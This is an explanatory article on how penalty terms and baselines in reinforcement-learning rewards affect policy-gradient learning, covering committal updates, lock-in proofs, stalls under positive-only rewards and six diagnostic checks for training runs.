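# Penalty terms in reinforcement-learning rewards: how they prevent collapse when every other reward is positive

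## How rewards change what an agent does

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to make decisions by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. Engineers use this method to steer robots, tune particle accelerators and train language models, and much of their work goes into choosing the rewards. One of the simplest choices is a penalty term, a negative number that the agent receives when it does something the designer wants to discourage, such as moving a machine outside its safe range.

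Penalties are usually used to discourage particular actions, but they can also help an agent keep learning. When every reward is positive, an agent sometimes settles into mediocre or bad actions and stops improving, even though a better action would earn a higher reward. Including a negative reward can prevent this.

### Policies, episodes and returns

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The training methods relevant here change those probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game, an attempt at tuning a machine, or an answer from a language model.

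The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, gives the usual formula for the return from step t onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last step of the episode)

Here r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return. With γ = 1 it counts in full, and with γ = 0 only the present step's reward counts. The return sums rewards over many steps because an action can have consequences long after the agent takes it, so an agent that always took the largest immediate reward would often do worse overall.

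The agent learns only what the action it took was worth, not which action was correct or what the others would have earned. Its choices also determine the data it learns from next, which Anzalone lists among the differences from ordinary supervised learning. An image classifier gets the same training photographs however badly it starts, but an agent that has almost stopped trying an action gets almost no further evidence for or against it.

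### An example with three actions

Suppose the agent faces the same situation in every episode and chooses one of three actions, each with a fixed reward. Finishing the task gives 1.0, idling inside the region where the designer wants the agent to stay gives 0.6, and leaving that region gives 0.2. Each episode lasts one step, so the return equals the reward and discounting has no effect. This kind of problem is called a multi-armed bandit. At first the agent is equally likely to choose each action, so its average reward is 0.6.

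A softmax policy is a common way to represent the probabilities. It keeps one adjustable score θ (theta) for each action and converts the scores like this:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / [exp(θ(finish)) + exp(θ(idle)) + exp(θ(leave))]

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the score for finishing is 2 higher than each of the other two, the agent finishes about 79 percent of the time. Finite scores can't make a probability exactly zero, but they can make it so small that the agent will not draw the action in any run of practical length. In a large system, a neural network computes the scores and training adjusts the network's weights, but the same formula converts scores to probabilities when the list of actions is fixed.

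### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy-gradient method, meaning that it improves the policy by small steps in the direction that raises the expected return. The agent draws an action a, receives the return G that follows, and changes its scores by

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a)

The step size η (eta) scales each update. The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the scores raises the log-probability of the sampled action fastest. A positive return moves the scores in that direction, and a larger return moves them farther. A negative return moves them in the opposite direction.

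The logarithm corrects for how often the agent samples each action. The gradient of log π(a) is the gradient of π(a) divided by π(a), so rare actions get a larger push each time the agent samples them. Without that division, frequent actions would become more likely just because the agent samples them more often.

For a softmax policy the gradient works out to something very plain. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, write the update for one sampled action a with reward R as follows:

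- sampled action: θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · (1 − π(a)) · R
- every other action b: θ(b) ← θ(b) − η · π(b) · R

If η = 0.15 and the agent's first draw is to finish, the score for finishing goes up by 0.15 × 2/3 × 1.0 = 0.10, and the other two scores each go down by 0.05. The probability of finishing rises from 33.3 to 36.7 percent, and each of the others falls to 31.6 percent.

That was a lucky draw. With equal probability the agent could have idled, which would have lowered the score for finishing by 0.03, or left, which would have lowered it by 0.01. The average over the three possible draws is (0.10 − 0.03 − 0.01) / 3 = +0.02. The same sum for idling comes to exactly zero, and for leaving to −0.02. So on average the update does what anyone would want. In general, the average change in an action's score is

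η · π(a) · (r(a) − average reward of the policy)

which is the exact slope of the expected reward, multiplied by the step size. Mei and colleagues show that this holds at every policy and not just at the starting point. In statistical terms, the sampled update is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

### Baselines and advantages

A baseline is a number b that the learning rule subtracts from the return R, so the update uses R − b. The baseline can be a running average of recent returns or a learned estimate of the return expected from the current state.

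Subtracting a number b from every return does not change the average direction of learning, provided that b is the same whichever action the agent takes. For example, suppose the agent is in the starting position and finishes one time in three. When it finishes, b adds −η · (2/3) · b to the score for finishing. When it does something else, b adds +η · (1/3) · b to that score. Weighted by how often they occur, these terms are −2/9 and +2/9 of ηb, so they cancel whether b is 0.6 or 1000. This holds in general because probabilities always add up to 1. A change in the scores that makes one action likelier must make others less likely by the same total, so the changes in probability sum to zero, and multiplying them all by the same constant still gives a sum of zero.

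Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline does not depend on the action. In the extreme case, subtracting each action's own reward would always leave zero, and the agent would never learn anything. A penalty for leaving the region applies to only one action, so it changes the average update.

An action's advantage is its return minus the policy's average return in that situation. At the start of the example, the advantages are +0.4 for finishing, 0 for idling and −0.4 for leaving. The formula for the average change multiplies the step size by the action's probability and its advantage. Advantages change as the policy changes. Once the agent finishes 80 percent of the time and splits the remainder evenly, its average reward is 0.88, and the advantage of idling has dropped to −0.28 although its reward is still 0.6. Weighted by the policy's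 probabilities, advantages always sum to zero, so unless all the actions tie, some advantages are negative even when every raw reward is positive.

### Regions, penalties and shaping

The permitted region is the set of states or outputs the designer wants the agent to stay within, and an exit penalty is a negative reward for leaving it. Reward shaping means adding reward terms to make learning easier without changing the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes classical reward shaping as adding an auxiliary signal to the task reward while still judging the result by the original objective.

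An exit penalty can change which policy is best, unlike potential-based shaping, which provably does not. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes an extra penalty near obstacles to change the best policy so that the agent keeps a wider distance from them. The paper calls this reward augmentation to distinguish it from potential-based shaping.

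A system at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, uses an exit penalty. In CERN's Proton Synchrotron, an accelerator that feeds the Large Hadron Collider, radio-frequency fields split each bunch of protons into three bunches that should be alike. Wulff and Lasheen (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, trained one agent to adjust the phases of those fields and another to adjust a voltage. The real machine allows only one attempt every 30 seconds to a minute, which is far too slow for training, so they simulated about 60,000 combinations of settings in advance. These covered phase errors of up to 20 degrees either way and voltages within 5 percent of a reference value.

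The permitted region is that grid because there are no data beyond its edge to compute what the beam would do. The rewards for each agent are as follows.

| What happens on a step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The bunches match to the target quality | +100, and the episode ends |
| The settings are in range but off target | a small negative amount, shrinking in bands as the match improves |
| Any setting leaves the simulated range | −5 |

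When a setting goes out of range, the agent also receives a dummy observation that indicates which one. This can easily happen by accident early in training. The phase agent begins an episode with errors of up to 10 degrees and can move each phase by up to 10 degrees per step, so two full steps in the wrong direction can take it out of range. After training, it reached the target in all 50 simulated test episodes, in 3.6 steps on average.

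Ordinary steps in this scheme already have negative rewards, and Wulff and Lasheen used Soft Actor-Critic, a more elaborate algorithm than REINFORCE. Their case therefore illustrates the penalty but doesn't test whether it prevents collapse when every other reward is positive. The three-action example is closer to that situation because the agent earns 0.2 for leaving, whereas an exit penalty would give it a negative reward.

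### Why learning could go wrong at all

The rewards in the example rank the actions correctly, with the highest reward for finishing and the lowest for leaving. They break a common convention by giving an undesirable action a positive reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a human trainer who gives positive rewards for desirable actions and negative ones for undesirable actions. However, the sign does not seem to matter, because subtracting 0.6 from every reward gives +0.4, 0 and −0.4 and leaves the best action unchanged. The average update also stays the same, since subtracting a constant from every reward in a one-step episode is equivalent to using a baseline.

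Having only positive rewards does not prevent REINFORCE from finding the best action on a problem like this one. Mei and colleagues prove that the plain update, with no baseline and a small enough constant step size, converges to the best action with probability 1 in any bandit problem where no two actions have the same average reward. The agent keeps exploring because the updates cannot shrink an action's probability faster than roughly 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and that is slow enough for the agent to try every action infinitely often.

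The theorem, though, only guarantees a result in the limit. The shortfall in reward shrinks like C/t, where the constant C depends on the rewards and the agent's starting policy, and can be large. The theorem also covers only a single repeated situation with a separate score for each action, which is much simpler than training a neural network to handle millions of situations on a fixed training budget.

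Suppose the policy has drifted to idling 98 percent of the time and taking each of the other actions 1 percent of the time. The average reward is still 0.6 and the advantage of finishing is still +0.4, but the average update now raises the score for finishing by only 0.0006, about one thirty-third of what it was at the start.

The agent can end up idling even though the average update at first favours finishing and neither favours nor discourages idling. This can happen because the agent updates on one sampled action and its reward at a time, rather than on the average. When the reward is positive, the update makes that action more likely, whether or not it was a good one.

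## Why positive-only rewards can strengthen wrong actions

In the three-action example, suppose the step size is 0.5, each action has a probability of one third, and the agent first chooses to leave the region. Leaving is the worst action, but it still earns a reward of 0.2, so its score rises by 0.5 × 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.067 and the other two scores each fall by 0.033. The probability of leaving rises from 0.333 to 0.356.

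On average, though, the update makes leaving less likely. These are the probabilities after each possible first draw:

| First draw | Finish | Idle | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Idle | 0.299 | 0.403 | 0.299 |
| Leave | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.356 |
| Average of the three | 0.357 | 0.333 | 0.310 |

Leaving becomes less likely only when the agent takes another action. Its probability falls on average because finishing and idling earn more, so taking either one lowers the other actions' scores by more than leaving does. If leaving instead earned −0.2, taking it would immediately cut its probability to 0.311, while a reward of zero would change nothing. When all rewards are positive, an agent can't learn that an action is bad by taking it; it has to keep taking better actions instead.

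That becomes a problem because the agent draws its next action from the policy it has just changed. As an action becomes more likely, the agent takes it more often, and each update strengthens it again. In about 6 percent of runs, the agent idles three times in a row, which raises the probability of idling from 33 to 53 percent and cuts the probability of finishing to 24 percent. The agent has not tried finishing in those three episodes, so it has no evidence that idling is better. It is also more likely to get stuck idling than leaving, because idling earns a larger reward and each update therefore strengthens it more.

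### Baselines with equal noise and opposite results

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) use the term "committal behaviour" for when an update makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. They studied it by changing the baseline, which is subtracted from the reward. Subtracting a baseline of −1 from rewards of 1 and 0 gives 2 and 1, so a low enough baseline has the same effect as making every reward positive.

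Researchers usually use a baseline to reduce variance, which is how widely the sampled updates scatter around their average. Chung and colleagues wanted to rule out variance as the explanation. They used the fact that variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so setting the baseline 0.5 above the value that minimizes variance gives exactly the same variance as setting it 0.5 below.

Their test problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and an unfavourable start, with probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 percent. They trained with natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update by the geometry of the policy. For a softmax policy, it changes only the score of the sampled action:

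θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · (R − b) / π(a)

With the lower baseline, the policies quickly converged on a single action, and some of the 15 runs settled on the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 reached the best action, though more slowly. Some runs also failed with the unshifted minimum-variance baseline, because it can lie below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then still makes that action more likely. The two shifted cases had equal noise but differed in how often a sampled action was strengthened, so noise can't explain their different results.

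An even simpler problem has two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0. Chung and colleagues ran natural policy gradient on it with a baseline of −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the wrong arm in 5 percent of runs at the smallest step size, 14 percent at the middle one and 22 percent at the largest.

Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a task with many steps. In a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms, goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 lay in the rooms next to the start, and a goal worth 1 lay in the farthest room. When they set the baseline 1 below its minimum-variance value, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. The evidence for ordinary policy gradient is weaker. On the same grid, raising or lowering its baseline by equal amounts made little difference. When they scaled those shifts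 to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but lowered its returns.

### How a run of bad luck can last for ever

A softmax policy can keep choosing a wrong action forever, even though it never gives any action a probability of zero. Chung and colleagues proved this in their Proposition 1 for the two-armed problem with natural policy gradient, a fixed step size and a fixed baseline below zero. Under these conditions, there is a positive probability that the agent picks the wrong arm in every episode.

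The probability of drawing the wrong arm forever is the chance of drawing it the first time, times the chance of drawing it again, and so on. Every factor is below 1, but the infinite product can stay above zero if the factors approach 1 quickly enough. For instance, 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … comes to about 0.29, whereas 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … shrinks to zero. The first product stays above zero because the chances of escaping to a different arm at each draw (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) add up to only 1, whereas in the second they (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) add up to infinity.

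Under natural policy gradient, each draw of the wrong arm moves the score by at least the step size times the size of the baseline, however likely the policy already is to draw that arm. After t such draws in a row, the chance of drawing the right arm has therefore shrunk at least as fast as e^(−ct) for some positive constant c. These chances have a finite sum, so the product is of the first kind and stays above zero.

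The same calculation works for the three-action example. With natural policy gradient, a step size of 0.5 and no baseline, the product for idling is about 0.05, so roughly one run in 20 would idle in every episode. For leaving, it is about 1 in 5,000, because a reward of 0.2 moves the score more slowly. Neither figure includes runs that try several actions before settling on one.

Proposition 2 shows exactly where the danger begins in the two-armed problem. Let p be the probability of the right arm. The minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p, and Chung and colleagues shift it by a constant ε:

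- If ε is below −1, the policy can converge to the wrong arm.
- If ε is between −1 and 1, the policy converges in probability to the right arm.
- If ε is 1 or more, the policy at some point comes as close as one likes to always choosing the right arm, but the proof doesn't show that it stays there.

The effect of drawing the wrong arm changes sign at ε = −1. When the policy has almost settled on the wrong arm, p is close to zero and the baseline is close to 1 + ε. The wrong arm gives a reward of 0, which becomes about −(1 + ε) after the baseline is subtracted. If ε is above −1, this is negative, and drawing the wrong arm makes the policy less likely to choose it again. If ε is below −1, both arms have positive rewards after subtraction, so drawing the wrong arm makes the policy more likely to choose it again.

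Another of their theorems supports the idea that the loop between policy and data causes the problem. Suppose the agent draws its actions from a separate policy and reweights the updates to correct for the difference. Natural policy gradient then converges in probability to the best action with any bounded baseline, even a very low one, if the separate policy's lowest action probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

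### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this reasoning into a measure that applies to any learning rule. Imagine that the agent draws the same action a at every step, whatever its policy, and apply the update each time. The committal rate for a is the largest exponent α for which

tᵅ · (1 − πₜ(a))

stays bounded as t grows. If the probability of doing anything else shrinks like 1/t, the committal rate is 1. If it shrinks like 1/t², the rate is 2, and if it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

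Natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, and plain REINFORCE with a softmax policy has a rate of exactly 1. The plain update multiplies the reward by 1 − π(a), so its steps shrink as the policy settles on an action. If the agent in the three-action example kept idling, with a step size of 0.5, the total probability of the other actions would fall roughly as 2.2/t under the plain update, which is too slow for the agent to idle forever.

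Mei and colleagues proved that the policy can converge to the best action with probability 1 only if every wrong action has a committal rate of at most 1. They also extended the lock-in result for natural policy gradient from two actions to any number, showing that each action, however poor, has a positive chance of taking over the policy. A low committal rate isn't sufficient for convergence to the best action, because a rule that never changes the policy has a rate of zero but learns nothing.

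A high committal rate lets a learning rule converge faster. But suppose the rule commits to the best action and at least one wrong action at the same rate, and drawing the best action more often never makes that action less likely. Then the rule can either converge to the best action with probability 1 or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids this trade-off, but choosing it requires knowing those rewards in advance.

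Mei and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning results vary so much between random seeds because some runs lock in to a wrong action while others converge quickly. If so, it makes sense to do several runs and keep the best. With the 22 percent failure rate from the two-armed experiment, three independent runs would all fail only about 1 percent of the time. Two widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, build on natural policy gradient, but in practice they usually also subtract a learned baseline, so the theorem about raw positive rewards doesn't apply to them directly.

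Researchers studying learning automata had met much the same trade-off by the 1970s. A learning automaton keeps a list of action probabilities and adjusts it after each response from its environment, which in the simplest case is either success or failure. Kumpati Narendra and M. A. L. Thathachar's 1974 survey of the field describes several adjustment rules. Under one of them, the linear reward-inaction scheme, a success moves the probability of the chosen action a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and a failure changes nothing. A string of lucky successes with the wrong action shrinks the other probabilities geometrically, so the automaton can settle permanently on that action. Making the fraction smaller reduces this risk but slows learning.

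Under the linear reward-penalty scheme, a failure also lowers the probability of the chosen action. This prevents lock-in, but the automaton never fully settles on the best action. Suppose one action fails 20 percent of the time and another 60 percent. With equal step sizes for success and failure, the automaton chooses the better action only about 75 percent of the time in the long run. Making the step after a failure much smaller than the step after a success raises that share close to 100 percent, still without lock-in.

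### Plain REINFORCE always recovers, but it can take very long

The lock-in proofs do not extend to plain REINFORCE. The 2023 theorem by Mei and colleagues guaranteed convergence for small enough steps, but Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Small steps no more* that this meant a step size of at most about 0.00007 on one of their four-action test problems. They proved that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size.

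The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent draws the best action only a finite number of times. That action's score then stays within finite limits. Because the plain update can't concentrate the policy on one action too quickly, the agent must draw at least two other actions infinitely often. The worst of these eventually earns less than the policy's average, so its score can't grow without limit, and neither can the ratio of its probability to the best action's. But that ratio must grow without limit if the agent draws one action infinitely often and the other only finitely often. The agent therefore draws the best action infinitely often, and a further argument shows that the policy converges to it.

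Robertson, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, extended the result from a single repeated decision to tasks with many steps. They showed that the agent tries every action infinitely often, and they removed the requirement that no two actions tie. So researchers have proved that natural policy gradient can lock in permanently, and that plain REINFORCE, at least in the settings these theorems cover, cannot. The theorems make different assumptions:

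| Result | Learning rule | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong arm can win for ever (Chung and colleagues) | Natural policy gradient | Two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, a fixed negative baseline, a constant step size |
| Sure convergence requires a committal rate of at most 1 (Mei and colleagues) | Any rule that learns from its own draws | One situation, positive rewards without noise |
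| The best action wins at any step size (Mei and colleagues) | Plain REINFORCE, no baseline | One situation, bounded rewards, no ties, a separate score for each action |
| The same for tasks with many steps (Robertson and colleagues) | Plain REINFORCE | Episodes of limited length, a constant step size; ties are allowed |

None of the convergence theorems gives a recovery time. Mei and colleagues tested plain REINFORCE on four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. They did ten runs of a million steps at each of four step sizes. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged. At 100, one run was still stuck at the end, and another recovered after a long stretch with almost no progress. At 1,000, three runs were still stuck at the end. Two of the four average rewards were negative, so these stalls show the effect of very large steps and not of positive rewards alone.

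Stalls also occur at ordinary step sizes when the effective rewards are all positive. Chung and colleagues ran plain policy gradient 40 times on their three-action problem with a step size of 0.5, starting from equal probabilities. Some runs with the low baseline had not reached the best action when training ended, while all runs with the higher baselines had.

Theorists have also studied regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with always taking the best action. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) analyses a continuous-time model of the plain update. When no two actions tie, the policy converges to the best one at any fixed learning rate, but the proof that regret grows only logarithmically requires a small rate.

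Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, shows how a larger learning rate can favour the wrong action in a similar model. Suppose two actions are nearly tied for best and many others are much worse. The poor actions lose their probability quickly, and random early rewards cause nearly all of it to go to one of the two good actions, when it should be split about equally. About half the time, the favoured action is the slightly worse one. Over a very long run, the regret then grows in proportion to the number of steps, unless the learning rate is no larger than about the square of the gap between the top two rewards. For a gap of 0.1, that is a rate of around 0.01.

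*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the positive half of that analysis to the ordinary step-by-step algorithm. Regret stays under control if the step size is at most about the square of the smallest gap, divided by the product of the largest gap and the logarithm of the number of steps. For the three-action example with a million episodes, this limit is about 0.014, up to a constant factor. A step size of 0.5 may still work, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

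### Stalling without any bad luck

The problem described so far comes from updating on one sampled action at a time. An agent could avoid it by computing the exact average update over all its actions, or nearly avoid it by averaging over a very large batch, but its learning can still stall.

On average, as before, each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a paper from Princeton, use this fact to work out which outputs of a language model gain probability during training. The rate for the probability itself takes one more step. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the action's own score minus a term that depends on all the scores. Its rate of change is therefore the rate of the action's own score minus the average rate of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. For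 an action with probability p and advantage A, this gives

rate of change of p = p · (pA − Σ q²B)

The sum runs over every action, including this one, where q is each action's probability and B is its advantage. The step size multiplies the whole expression.

An action with a positive advantage can therefore lose probability. It gains only if its pA is larger than the sum of p²A over all actions, and squaring p gives the most weight to actions that are already common. Suppose the agent finishes 2 percent of the time, idles 78 percent of the time and leaves 20 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.528, so finishing has an advantage of 0.472 and idling only 0.072. But pA for finishing is 0.009 and the sum is 0.031, so the probability of finishing falls. The probability that leaving loses goes to idling, because idling is so much more common than finishing.

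Once the agent idles almost all the time, the trend reverses, but recovery is very slow at first because the formula reduces to about 0.8p² times the step size. With a step size of 0.5, the probability of finishing takes about 270 exact updates to rise from 1 percent to 50 percent, about 2,500 from 0.1 percent, and about 25,000 from 0.01 percent.

In a sampled run the recovery is also uneven. When the probability of finishing is 0.01 percent, the agent finishes about once in 10,000 episodes. That one episode raises the score for finishing by about 1 relative to the score for idling. The idle episodes between finishes each earn a small positive reward, and together they reduce that gain by about 0.6, leaving a net gain of only 0.4. During these long gaps, the policy drifts steadily toward idling.

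The agent takes much longer to learn to finish when its starting probability of finishing is lower. If it begins by finishing 1 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between idling and leaving, exact updates first raise idling to about 99 percent and lower finishing to about 0.3 percent. It needs around 2,000 updates to reach 50 percent finishing. If it begins at 0.1 percent, finishing drops to about 0.003 percent, and reaching 50 percent takes around 200,000 updates.

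If the best action starts out ten times less likely, the detour is a hundred times longer. This matches a theorem by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*. With K actions, positive rewards, exact gradients and a best action that starts at a small probability x, plain REINFORCE needs at least on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps, or 1/x² for three actions. They also tested problems with 10 and 100 actions, where the best action had a reward of 1, the next best 0.7 and the others 0.3. The policy improved quickly at first, but its average reward then stayed at about 0.7, the reward of the second-best action, for a long time.

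Wang and colleagues address this problem while keeping all the rewards positive. In each round, the agent draws actions from a fixed copy of its policy and takes many update steps before refreshing the copy. With enough steps, each action's new probability approaches its old probability multiplied by its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The odds of finishing over idling grow by a factor of 1.0/0.6 per round, however small they were at first, so they rise from 1 in 10,000 to even in about 18 rounds. Each round needs on the order of 1/x steps, but the total is far below 1/x² when x is small.

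Shang and colleagues show that this kind of stall can happen even when some rewards are negative. In their main experiment, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre output, and it stayed there longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When they lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They prove that the difference in training time between the two cases can be arbitrarily large. Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and outputs that share no features, so that raising one output's score doesn't directly raise another's. If the best and mediocre outputs do share features, the mediocre one doesn't necessarily delay learning the best one.

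Since a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, it can't fix a stall that occurs with exact gradients. A penalty can, but only if it applies to the right action. In the Princeton experiment, the policy stalled even though the worst outputs already had negative rewards. Similarly, a penalty for leaving the region may not stop an agent from settling on idling.

Shang and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on prompts that each came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward scheme gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model met one constraint much more often than the other before training, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it met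 the two about equally often before training, both schemes tended to work well. With some unequal pairs, however, the model learned both constraints quickly under partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

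## Checking that this is the failure you have

When training stalls, the average reward stops rising and the agent keeps repeating one poor action. Committal updates can cause this, but so can several other faults, and an exit penalty makes some of them worse. Six checks help tell the causes apart. The first three need only the training logs, the next two need new runs, and the last needs an estimate of how well the best policy would do.

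### Check 1: the share of positive updates

Plain REINFORCE weights each sampled action's update by the return, and most other methods weight it by the return minus a baseline, often rescaled. You can check for this failure by logging the weight in its final form and counting how often it is positive, first over all samples and then over only those in which the agent left the region.

In the three-action example without a baseline, every weight is positive, including the weight for leaving. That makes committal updates possible but doesn't prove that they caused the stall. If leaving already gets negative weights, the agent is learning to avoid it, and the stall probably has another cause.

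The overall share of samples with positive weights can be misleading. The earlier policy finishes 2 percent of the time, idles 78 percent and leaves 20 percent. Even when the baseline is that policy's exact average reward, finishing and idling both get positive weights, so 80 percent of samples have positive weights even though leaving always gets a negative one.

The size of the weights matters too. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) examines GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models. GRPO draws several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Entropy closely followed the ratio between the total weight on successful answers and the total weight on failed ones. Too much weight on successful answers made entropy collapse, but too much on failed ones caused a different kind of collapse.

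*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes the opposite kind of collapse. The trainer made many updates from the same old batch of answers, with loose limits on each change. These updates kept lowering the probability of low-scoring answers until they were extremely unlikely, and then the policy collapsed. Adding a penalty to a run like that would probably do harm.

### Check 2: entropy, and the action it is concentrating on

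Entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over the actions. It is 1.10 when the three actions are equally likely and 0.11 when one has a probability of 98 percent and the others 1 percent each. It is equally low whether the common action is finishing or idling, so every entropy log should also include the most frequent actions.

A rule that stops training whenever entropy falls too low can stop a good run. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes how such a rule stopped a language model's training on mathematics problems at around step 50, when the model's score on held-out problems had just risen from 0.508 to 0.586 in ten steps. After Verma resumed the run, the score reached 0.653. If entropy is low but the held-out score is climbing and rewards still vary, the policy is probably just getting better at the task.

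High entropy doesn't prove that a policy is healthy either. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents whose reasoning stayed varied on any one prompt but became much the same across prompts. To detect this, they measured how likely the model found each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the prompt that produced the reasoning ranks first no more often than chance (1 time in 64 for a batch of 64 prompts), the reasoning has stopped depending on the prompt. One such measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated slightly negatively. For a simpler agent, the equivalent test is to compare its action probabilities between situations that call for different actions.

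The spread of rewards can give an earlier warning of collapse than their average. In one experiment in *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent learned to cross a slippery grid. The standard deviation of its rewards dropped sharply at step 40, but its average reward didn't collapse until step 90.

### Check 3: the rate of leaving the region

A plot of the average return and the share of episodes in which the agent leaves the region shows whether leaving is becoming more common. If it is, and the samples of leaving have positive weights, an exit penalty targets the right action.

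If leaving is becoming rarer while idling takes over, a penalty on leaving targets an action that is already disappearing and can speed up the stall. With exact updates, changing the reward for leaving from 0.2 to −1 makes the probability of finishing fall nearly six times as fast for the policy in check 1. The penalty raises the advantages of idling and finishing equally, but idling is far more common, so it gets nearly all the benefit.

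A high exit rate isn't always a fault. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to move forward, resetting it with a reward of −10 whenever it was about to fall. When the algorithm SAC counted rewards beyond each reset, the resulting policy led to about 164 resets in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 when it counted only the rewards up to the reset. The policy with more resets earned more reward per step (8.0 against 6.2) because the gain from moving aggressively outweighed the reset penalties.

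### Check 4: the spread across random seeds

Rerunning the training with different random seeds and recording which action each run settles on can help show whether committal updates are the cause. If they are, some seeds should reach the best action while others get stuck, possibly on different actions. Three seeds are too few, because if 20 percent of runs fail, all three will still succeed about half the time. With ten seeds, that happens only about 11 percent of the time.

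Repeating the comparison at a smaller and a larger step size also helps. If larger steps leave more runs stuck, as Chung and colleagues found, that suggests committal updates, although large steps cause other problems too.

If every seed ends up at the same poor action, luck is less likely to be the cause. The reward may favour that action, or the agent may never find anything better. But a policy that starts with a very small chance of finishing can also drift to idling in every seed, even with exact updates.

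### Check 5: a rerun with a constant subtracted

The most direct test is to subtract a constant from every reward and train again with the same seeds and step size. In the three-action example, subtracting 0.8 turns the rewards into +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, so drawing a wrong action now lowers that action's probability. If the seeds that got stuck now learn to finish, the all-positive rewards probably caused the failure. If they still get stuck, the cause is probably something else.

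This works because each episode in the example lasts one step. Wan and colleagues note that when episodes can end early, shifting all the rewards changes the problem. Suppose finishing takes ten steps, with a reward of 0.1 on each of the first nine and 1.0 on the last, while leaving on the first step gives 0.2. Finishing then earns 1.9, far more than leaving. After subtracting 0.5 from every step, finishing earns −3.1 and leaving earns −0.3, so leaving at once becomes the better choice. Subtracting the constant from the return inside the learning rule avoids this, because there it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the task.

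The test doesn't work with GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average reward. Any constant added to every reward cancels exactly, so positive raw rewards can't make all the weights positive.

Methods that learn to predict returns can fail for another reason when rewards have a large offset. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in a simulated running robot task, four standard algorithms lost 55 to 96 percent of their advantage over a random policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 100 per step adds 10,000 to the value of every state, and small errors in estimating that number can hide the differences between good and bad states. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that subtracting a running average of the rewards makes such methods insensitive to the offset.

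Subtracting 100 from the reward did about as much damage as adding it. If committal updates were the cause, the sign should matter, since only the positive shift makes the agent more likely to repeat its mistakes. So if large shifts in both directions hurt equally, the value estimates are the more likely cause.

### Check 6: a comparison with the best achievable policy

To tell whether the reward itself favours the bad behaviour, you need to know what the best policy would do under the reward exactly as written. Checks on the updates can't show this. In a small problem, value iteration can compute the best policy by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, until the values stop changing.

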